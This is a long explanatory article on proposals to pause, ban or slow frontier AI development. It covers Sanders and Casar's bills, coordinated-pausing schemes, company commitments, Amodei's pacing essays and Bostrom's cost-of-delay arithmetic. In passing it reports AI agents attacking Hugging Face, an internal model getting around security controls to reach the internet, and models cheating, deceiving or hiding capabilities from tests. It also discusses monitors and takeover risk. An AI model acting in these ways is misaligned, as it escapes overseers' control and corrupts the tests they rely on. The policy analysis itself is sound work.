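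He wants Britain to lead, and points out that it helped negotiate the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation, chemical weapons and land mines. He also says that it regulated in vitro fertilisation before the technology had fully matured. That precedent is loose, since the first IVF baby was born in 1978 and Parliament did not legislate until 1990. A better parallel may be the 1990 law's ban on keeping a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days, which nobody could do at the time. But nobody has a measure of how close a model is to superintelligence that is as simple for an inspector to check as a count of days.

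Hunt says Britain could adopt a prohibition without sacrificing growth by regulating only the most powerful models and letting useful applications grow. A British ban would have little direct effect on OpenAI or Anthropic, whose main operations are in the United States. It would be useful mainly for helping to bring about an international agreement.

### The data-centre moratorium

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the US Senate on 25 March as S. 4214, and announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The bill would stop companies from building new AI data centres or upgrading existing ones, including work already under way.

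The bill counts a site as an AI data centre if it meets either of two tests. The first is that its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. The second is that the site has a power capacity above 20 megawatts and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or uses liquid cooling. AI hardware typically has these features. A server with eight H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so two in a rack reach the threshold, while racks of ordinary servers usually draw much less. But a large supercomputer for weather forecasting could also meet the second test, even if it never ran an AI model.

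Construction could resume only after Congress had passed one or more laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity"
- workers share in the economic gains, through policies that prevent AI from displacing them and spread the companies' wealth
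- new data centres do not raise consumers' utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment
- affected communities can approve or reject each new data centre
- new data centres receive no government subsidies and create union jobs with strong labour standards

One of those laws would also have to state expressly that the moratorium is over. Congress alone would then decide whether the conditions hold, and a company could not argue in court that Congress has already done enough. A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, since one Congress cannot bind the next. The list of conditions is best understood as an agenda that Sanders hopes to advance by holding up construction.

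Most of that agenda concerns jobs, energy and local consent. It addresses catastrophic risk only through the approval of products before release, which would not have covered the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack.

The moratorium would not stop any training, either. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so an existing 20-megawatt data centre could power about 14,000 of them. Running at half their peak speed, which is typical of efficient training, they could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 17 days. Companies already have far larger sites. The moratorium would slow these companies only once they needed more chips than they had, though the ban on upgrades would make it harder to replace old chips with better ones.

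The export rule would have practical effects sooner. From the day the bill became law, the Commerce Department would have to block exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres to any country without laws comparable to those on Sanders's list. The United States would not yet have such laws itself, and it is hard to think of a country that has them all, so the rule would end most American exports of AI hardware. That partly addresses the worry that other countries would overtake the US during a halt, but it would also restrict exports to allies.

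The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee the day Sanders introduced it, and the bill had not advanced by June, according to the tracker Congress Docket (*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders's second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would permanently ban superintelligence, place a temporary pause on large models and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. He announced it on 3 September 2026 with Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

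The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of the department would adjust each year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, and companies could not deploy any they had not yet released. The research group Epoch AI had counted over 30 models above this threshold by June 2025, so the pause would reach all the leading developers. Read literally, it would also prevent companies from retraining a released model to fix a dangerous flaw, and prevent safety researchers from running experiments that change large models.

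The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. That is a much easier condition than FLI's or MIRI's, because nobody would have to show that alignment was solved. It would also depend heavily on the president, who would appoint the secretary and could shorten the pause by staffing the department quickly and issuing weak rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before starting development and get approval before deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

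Under the bill, company decision-makers and individuals acting on their own could go to prison for up to 20 years for reckless violations, a penalty the sponsors compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. The sponsors also want a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forcing a company to dissolve and cancelling its charter.

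Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, which also wants limits on superintelligence, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban, saying it preferred a more measured approach.

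Both versions were still in committee in November 2026, and they will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor in the House, has called for the pause and the ban to top the party's agenda in the new Congress. But President Trump opposes such controls, and his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models. If he vetoed the legislation, the sponsors would need many Republican votes to reach the two-thirds majority required in each chamber to override him.

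This may be why Casar now favours a "skinny bill" that deals only with recursive self-improvement (RSI), which he thinks some Republicans might support. He posted "Ban RSI" a day after METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

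### Trouble with the definitions

The definition of superintelligence changed between the bill's announcement and its introduction. Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. That definition could plausibly have covered products already on sale. OpenAI released Astra on the day of the announcement, and the company's president said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*.

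By 23 September the system had to exceed human performance across "most domains", according to the sponsors' release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. This is narrower, but it doesn't specify which humans the system has to outperform. A model might outperform the average adult in most fields years before it outperformed the best specialist in each. FLI avoids part of this problem by requiring superintelligence to outperform *all* humans, but there is no agreed list of cognitive tasks from which to work out what "most" means. Sanders added another requirement when he described superintelligence as a mind smarter than any human that can operate "independently beyond our control". A controllable superintelligence would be legal under that description, but the bill would ban it.

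A system also counts as superintelligence if it could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. No laboratory can test for that directly, and whether a system could do it depends partly on what people connect it to. A model with access to power grids and military networks can do more harm than the same model on an isolated computer.

The bill partly avoids these questions by also banning systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of the six listed traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) focuses on the first, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The list also includes the ability to hack, help design nuclear, chemical or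 biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, points out that the sponsors' press release describes today's models as able to hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". If the sponsors are right, the bill would outlaw the leading models immediately. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, which is true because many have none of these traits. But chatbots easily meet the criterion of deceiving humans, since they can write a convincing lie on request.

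The ban on precursors also conflicts with the pause. The pause would stop companies from deploying unreleased systems, which implies that they could keep selling the ones already on the market, but the ban would make it illegal to deploy many of those. The ban also covers possession, so read literally, it would apply to anyone who had downloaded an open model that was good at hacking.

Vagueness matters more here because of the prison terms. In criminal law, acting recklessly generally means going ahead despite knowing of a serious risk. An engineer who trained a new model knowing that it might become good at AI research would already be taking that risk. According to a petition on Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* page, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy answers such complaints by arguing that laws often regulate categories whose limits only experts can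 judge, and that by the time anyone could prove a system was superintelligent, it might be too late to act.

Yampolskiy is right about ordinary regulation. Drug companies can't tell from the word "safe" alone which medicines they may sell, so a regulator works out the details. But American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. The sponsors could fix much of this problem by having the new department publish a test for each trait and limiting the prison terms to people who ignore the results.

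A skinny bill would not have to define superintelligence, but it would still have to define recursive self-improvement. According to Reason, the current bill uses that phrase once without defining it. A definition that included AI-written code would ban much of the leading companies' ordinary work, but if it included only AI systems that run the whole research process without people, the ban might take effect too late to matter.

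### "Freeze AI Now"

The group Irreplaceable launched a campaign in autumn 2026 under the slogan "Freeze AI Now", with a petition and a national walkout on 20 October. Its partners include Public Citizen, the Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United and the Women's March, most of which work mainly on other causes. The campaign's page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, presents warnings from AI researchers that the technology might kill everyone alongside complaints about lost jobs, surveillance and damage to the climate. Like Sanders's data-centre bill, the campaign appeals to people who may disagree about which of these dangers is worst.

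The slogan alone leaves it unclear whether companies would have to stop training models, releasing them or building data centres. Irreplaceable is inspired by the nuclear freeze campaign, which brought about a million people to Central Park in June 1982. That campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons under an agreement that each could verify, a more definite demand that a government could accept or reject. A vaguer demand can attract a wider coalition, but its members may split once a legislator asks them what to put in a bill.

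### What would stop on the first day

FLI's statement is not a law, so its row in the table assumes that a government has adopted it as written.

| Proposal | Stops on the first day | Continues | Ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Work on superintelligence, once someone has defined it | All other AI development | Scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
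| S. 4214 | Building and upgrading AI data centres, and most exports of AI hardware | Training and running models in existing data centres | Congress passes the listed laws and expressly ends the moratorium |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Training or changing models of 10²⁵ FLOP or more, and releasing new ones | Smaller models and most existing products | The new department is fully staffed and has issued its rules |
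| Sanders and Casar's ban | Superintelligence and any system with a precursor trait, probably including today's leading models | Systems without those traits | Congress repeals it |

The statement could have almost no effect at first, because a company could say its next model was not superintelligence and nobody could prove otherwise before training finished. The pause is much easier to enforce because it uses a training compute threshold, though the secretary would have to keep lowering that threshold as algorithms improved. The ban on precursors could stop the most development on the first day, but how much it stopped would depend on prosecutors and courts.

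### The argument for a permanent ban

Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose banning superintelligence outright. Stop AI also demands that nobody ever build it. In American law, "permanent" means only that the ban has no exit condition. Congress could still repeal it, as Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, but no official could decide the technology had become safe and let a company build it.

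FLI's Anthony Aguirre argues that people should never develop some capabilities. According to FLI, his study *Control Inversion* explains why superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". A government or company might build such a system expecting a tool, then find that it had to rely on the system's judgment because no human could check its decisions or keep up with them. People could lose control this way even if the system never turned against them. Aguirre and other signatories of FLI's statement also think that giving up these capabilities would be a small sacrifice, since narrower tools could provide much of what people want from AI in medicine and science.

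Others claim that controlling a superintelligence is impossible in principle, a view Yampolskiy has defended for years. One version of the argument relies on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. Suppose a perfect safety test could tell whether any given program would ever cause harm. Someone could take any harmless program and add an instruction to do something harmful as soon as it finished. The new program would cause harm only if the original finished, so testing the new program would show whether the original finishes. Because no procedure can do that for every program, a perfect safety test cannot exist.

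The proof is sound, but it doesn't show that a controllable superintelligence is impossible. Engineers need only build one program that they can show to be safe, not a test that works on every possible program. They can already show that some simple software is safe, but nobody can yet do so for today's models. That is a good reason not to trust present methods, though better ones may appear.

If control is impossible, FLI's conditional ban would never end either, as long as scientists judged the question correctly. A permanent ban protects against their getting it wrong. Companies with trillions of dollars at stake would press for a finding that superintelligence was safe, and a mistake might be irreversible. But if researchers learned to control superintelligence, a permanent ban would hold back a safe technology until Congress lifted it.

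Gary Marcus, who signed the 2023 letter, rejects the permanent ban for similar reasons. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, posted on the day of the announcement, Marcus (2026) wrote that the bill went too far, objecting to its permanence and to the United States acting alone. He wants a federal AI agency, which he recommended to the Senate in 2023. He also thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, until people have much better ideas about regulation and alignment.

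## Pausing at a danger threshold, or slowing down instead

Many people who take the risks of AI seriously would not stop its development today. Some would stop only when a test shows that a model is dangerous. Others would slow development so that safety work can keep up. People often support both because they think researchers can learn more about controlling AI from today's models and their immediate successors than from anything they had before.

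Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Researchers can watch a capable model cheat or deceive, try a remedy and see whether it works, which they could hardly do with the models of 2023. Amodei believes that if developers spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, argues that a slowdown is most valuable later, when AI systems are good enough to help with the safety research.

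Delaying advanced AI could also delay cures for disease. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Anyone who shares even part of Amodei's hope will want a good reason for each year of delay.

The middle position, pausing at a danger threshold, works only if tests detect the danger in time and developers then act on the results. MIRI wants an early halt because it doubts that anyone can tell how dangerous a model will be before it exists.

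### Stopping when a test fails

*Coordinated pausing*, a September 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, describes how such a halt might work. Testers would check every frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or developing biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it and hold back its release. Other developers would then stop work on similar models, restrict access to any they had already released, and publish no related research. Participants would therefore have to keep the weights of their frontier models private.

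During the pause, the developer would isolate the model, find out why it had failed and add safeguards. Work would resume once the model met a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett offered four versions of the scheme, with the same trigger but different people in charge:

| Version | Who tests | Who checks that developers stop | Who lets them resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outside testers or both | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and public pressure | Each developer for itself |
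| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all the developers | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Alaga and Schuett thought voluntary pausing was better than nothing, but they expected money, prestige or national interest to outweigh public pressure when the stakes were high. A contract would be firmer, although a company could still pay the penalty instead of pausing. They found a mutual auditor especially promising because every company would face the same tests and none would evaluate itself. Eventually they wanted the law to require pausing, which is the only version that gives a democratic government a say.

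Antitrust law is an obstacle to pauses that companies arrange without a government. Competitors who agree to stop work can look like a cartel, and American courts may not accept public safety as a defence. A shared auditor might help, since the companies would not have to talk to each other. A company might also trigger a pause dishonestly, either to hold back its rivals if it is ahead or to catch up if it is behind.

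Alaga and Schuett did not say how dangerous a model must be to fail. They wanted the threshold to be high, because a pause is so disruptive, but low enough to catch dangerous models. They suggested a stricter standard for resuming, with harder and more varied tests. That seems sensible, because a developer could otherwise retrain a model until it passed the test it had failed, which might only hide the dangerous ability. In a survey they cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that leading developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though the word "sufficiently" makes that easy to agree with.

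The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in 2025, would apply a similar idea internationally. Developers that passed a compute threshold would come under close oversight, including audits of their models, information security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The institutes would have to decide what counts as unacceptable, and presumably also when the risk had fallen far enough for work to resume. MIRI's draft, by contrast, would ban training above its upper compute limit from the start.

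### What became of the companies' promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, requires extra safeguards as models reach set levels of capability. It originally committed the company to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards, but Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. The Next Web reported that the organisers of a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited that decision.

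Anthropic already faced competition from less careful companies when it made the promise in 2023, so that competition is a weak defence, though it is the usual one. A voluntary commitment like this is little burden to a company until the company has to keep it.

OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face and it found preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach "Critical", a level of hacking ability defined in its own safety framework. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. In August, OpenAI said its largest planned reinforcement learning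 run was still on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI also adopted a stopping rule for training and testing its more capable models. Automated monitors track what the models do with software tools. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

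OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and released the model on 3 September. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), Altman said the whole industry should coordinate on safety standards, but OpenAI had so far acted alone. In Alaga and Schuett's terms, one developer paused and the others did not follow. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that a week after the release, Altman was talking to staff about a joint voluntary pause with rival companies.

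OpenAI stopped work a second time in September, after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. This time it paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. These episodes show that a leading company can interrupt its work and survive. They are weaker evidence that it would sustain a long pause, since OpenAI chose what to halt and when to restart.

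### The employees' letter

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 asked for the means to slow down, so people could sign it without agreeing on how dangerous AI was or when a slowdown should begin. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* calls the drafting masterly. The letter's unlikely signatories included Ball, who had objected strongly to FLI's conditional ban and had since joined OpenAI. He said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that failing to plan for one would be negligent.

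Other signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. In June, Anthropic had already raised the idea of a global mechanism to slow or pause development, loosely modeled on Cold War agreements on intermediate-range missiles, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

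The signatories were still a small minority of the staff at their companies. One count on the evening of 28 July, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The staff numbers include many people who do no research, and senior researchers seem to have signed at a much higher rate. The count is little evidence of what the other employees think.

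Soares, the MIRI researcher, thought the letter was decent but too soft. The letter opens by saying that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this is "not guaranteed". Soares replied that if experts were arguing over whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of destroying civilisation, someone would close the bridge at once. Some signatories were nearly as blunt. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, and should start building the trust and infrastructure for either now.

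### Four options for the US government

About a week after the letter, the AI Futures Project suggested how the US government could slow its own companies. It called the proposals tentative and said it had spent less than a week on them.

The simplest option is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could require companies to spend all their computing power on running finished models for outside customers. Companies would keep earning money but have no computing power left for training. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could do this with almost no preparation, and sees it as a stopgap. Companies might generate training data to use after the ban, and their engineers would still find cheaper ways to run models.

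A second option would allow a little progress by requiring companies to devote perhaps 70% of their computing power to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. The obvious way to cheat is to call capability research "safety". Regulators would struggle to catch this because much research serves both purposes. Alaga and Schuett had already pointed out that training a model on human feedback can make it more capable as well as safer.

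The AI Futures Project's answer, which it credits to Hubinger, is to make companies publish the results of everything they run on the safety share, along with most of the code. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay for the work and give the benefit to its competitors. But a company might also keep its best methods out of experiments it had to publish, which would make the research less relevant to its real models. The group would therefore start with a share of about 5% and raise it if the arrangement worked. It assumes that even at 25%, some of the safety work would improve capabilities, which would advance as if the company devoted about a tenth of its computing power to them.

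The third option would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would delay any chance for a misaligned model to sabotage research or shape its successor, and the public would probably get to use each model before companies used it to help build the next one. The rule would have the most effect if self-improvement turned out to be fast, so people who doubt that it will be fast should mind the rule less. To enforce it, auditors would have to decide which of a model's activities count as AI research.

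The group's ideal is the fourth option, a legal limit on risk itself. Independent assessors with access to each company would estimate the chance that its work over the coming period would lead to disaster, and the company would have to keep that estimate below a set level. A company could move faster when it had good evidence of safety and would have a reason to choose safer methods even if they were less efficient.

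In the group's example, assessors expect a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover at full speed, and think regulation could reduce it to around 40% while the US stayed ahead of China. The period in question lasts eighteen months at full speed, so a 40% total risk spread over three leading companies allows each an average of roughly 1% a month (over 54 company-months, 1 − 0.99⁵⁴ is about 42%). But pacing is meant to lengthen the period, and over thirty months the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60%. Regulators would therefore have to lower the limit as development slowed.

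The group calls the 1% figure enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Nobody can measure the chance of an AI takeover that precisely, and the group worries that companies would press assessors to find their models safe, or that a government would use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. A rule about shares of computing power is cruder but much harder to manipulate.

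The group wants the government to start with the simplest option and work towards the harder ones, choosing either the second or the third. It is confident that aggressive pacing should begin no later than when AI can fully automate coding, which its members then expected between 2027 and 2030. They disagreed about whether to begin sooner, but all favoured trying a moderate version immediately.

### Amodei's two essays

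Amodei's September essay set out three steps. The first is for every frontier company to take in embedded evaluators, outside experts with much the same access as employees. They would examine a company's training process and its finished models, and could publish their findings, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security. Without people inside, nobody could check whether a company that promised to slow down had done so. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

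In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and governments would grant them narrow exemptions from antitrust law. Amodei prefers checkpoints, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Once a model reached a set capability level, its developer would need evidence of particular safety properties before developing it further or releasing it. This reverses the burden of proof in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, where work continues unless testers find a danger.

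The third step is global coordination, which Amodei divides into four levels:

- bans on especially dangerous uses, such as developing biological weapons
- compulsory safety assessments before release
- limits on AI's ability to improve itself
- wider restrictions on the pace of development

He thinks agreement on dangerous uses and safety testing is more achievable than a global slowdown, and he wants the US to keep its lead over China throughout. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown. Musk, who supported the plan, added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

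By November Amodei wanted legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks before each new training run, before using a model internally and before selling it. Government bodies or licensed independent organisations would test the models, and a regulator could block the release of any that were too dangerous, as UA.News explains. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and the last principle is pacing the frontier. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

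Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. The wait would give people time to study each model before it helps build the next. In September he thought such limits might be easier to get around than tests of how models behave, so he seems to have become more willing to accept an imperfect rule.

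Anthropic has already taken some of these steps. It has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period, with an exemption for safety research. It has postponed its next large training run, and it has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following them. The company says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Smaller research runs continue, and Amodei admits they will make up for part of the delay.

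A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in intelligence. Altman and Brockman argue that even a system designed to obey could become impossible to control once people no longer understood its decisions. Like the bans on superintelligence, these limits would need an agreed measure of intelligence.

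The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

### How much time a waiting period buys

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) was almost speechless at the 14 days. He had already compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe thing is to stop. After the second essay, he thought he should have written 85 instead of 50.

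Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from AI of extreme capability. The most that each waiting period could add is then easy to work out:

| Rule | Wait per model | Most it could add over six generations |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's current practice | 14 days | 12 weeks |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days | 12 to 18 months |
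| AI Futures Project's third option | About 9 months | About 4½ years |

The real delay would be shorter, because companies could keep using older models for research during the wait. The delay would also depend on what counts as a new generation. A company that released many small improvements would wait more often, unless it could argue that none of them advanced the frontier.

Amodei presents the 14 days as an experiment that Anthropic may extend, and says that even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately working on its successor. The short wait is useful if the main danger is a fault that people could find in two weeks. But only the two longer waits come close to the extra year or two that Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk, and Anthropic has adopted neither.

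### Doubts about tests, thresholds and self-regulation

A conditional pause depends on tests that can miss problems. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had revealed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. Developers may also train a model to pass the tests, or a model may hide what it can do. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect a model that deliberately underperforms, for instance by giving it extra training on the task and seeing whether its score jumps.

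A test can be dangerous. Alaga and Schuett compared some tests to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous to study it. The Hugging Face attack began during a test of this kind.

Defenders of the middle position reply that tests improve with each failure, and that evaluators inside a company can notice problems that a fixed exam would not reveal. OpenAI's experience in July supports them. But OpenAI learned from a failure that did little damage, and MIRI fears the first failure that nobody can undo.

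Critics also point out that companies have reached their own danger thresholds without a lasting stop. Astra is the clearest case, since OpenAI released it within four weeks of deciding that it might have critical hacking abilities. The companies can answer that a threshold is meant to bring in stronger safeguards, and that a pause is needed only until those are ready. That is a reasonable safety policy, and Anthropic's works this way, but it means that reaching a threshold doesn't stop anything by itself. The result depends on who decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and so far the companies have decided.

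In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) sees this as the main problem with Amodei's plan. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but notes that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to go public. He does not think the industry should police itself. A startup founder quoted by Freedom Bunker has nearly the opposite worry. The founder objects that Amodei spends pages on controlling AI and none on controlling the officials who would regulate it, and fears that the large companies would end up writing the rules.

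Amodei responds to Karpf's concern by saying that he wants binding law and that nobody should trust large technology companies' self-regulation as a complete solution. Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but he doubts that the proposed audits have enough force, since a company could probably game a risk report if it wanted to. He adds that embedded evaluators have not received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. He also wishes Amodei would say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined. Mowshowitz argues that Amodei ought to say yes if his main objection is that authoritarian states would get ahead. If Amodei would still refuse, his case rests on the benefits of AI and on his belief that companies can build it safely, which Mowshowitz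 does not think he has justified.

Legislation may also come too late for the dangers Amodei has in mind. In September he warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after Congress passed it. The Indian Express reports that Amodei wants companies to set standards together in the meantime, with evaluators on the inside to check them, which would leave the companies policing themselves for at least those 18 months.

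## The case against a moratorium

Opponents of a halt disagree among themselves. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (August 2026) lists three basic objections: that nobody can coordinate a pause, that AI's potential benefits are too great to delay, and that AI is too weak to be worth pausing. The first depends largely on whether rival states would keep to an agreement. The second is the most serious, because people may die waiting for cures that AI could have found.

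### What a year's delay costs the living

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom argues that a well-aligned superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths. Bostrom is a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about the technology. He compares developing it to a risky operation that may kill a patient with severe heart disease who will die without treatment, and he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

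Bostrom's simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. The average living person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence lowered everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If *p* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any *p* below about 97%. He has since said that this does not make a 97% risk acceptable, because the model leaves out too much.

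Most advocates of a moratorium want to delay superintelligence, so it is more useful to ask how much a year's delay must reduce the chance of catastrophe to be worthwhile. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose superintelligence would prevent nearly all these deaths, and a year's delay would lower the chance of catastrophe from *p* to *p* − *d*. A living person's chance of a good outcome is then 1 − *p* without the delay and 0.9925 × (1 − *p* + *d*) with it. The delay is worthwhile if *d* is more than about 0.75% of (1 − *p*).

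When the risk of catastrophe is small, a year's delay has to cut it by about 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. The required cut falls to 0.6 points at a risk of 20% and to just under 0.4 at 50%, because many of the people who die during the wait would have died in the catastrophe anyway. Someone who puts the risk at 20% should favour waiting if a year of research would remove more than about 3% of that risk.

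Bostrom also works out how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. In the table, a 10% annual reduction takes a 20% risk to 18% after one year.

| Risk at the start | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
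| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait makes sense only when the risk is high and research makes steady but moderate progress. If research is fast, it is soon complete and a long wait is unnecessary, while if it is very slow, waiting is usually pointless.

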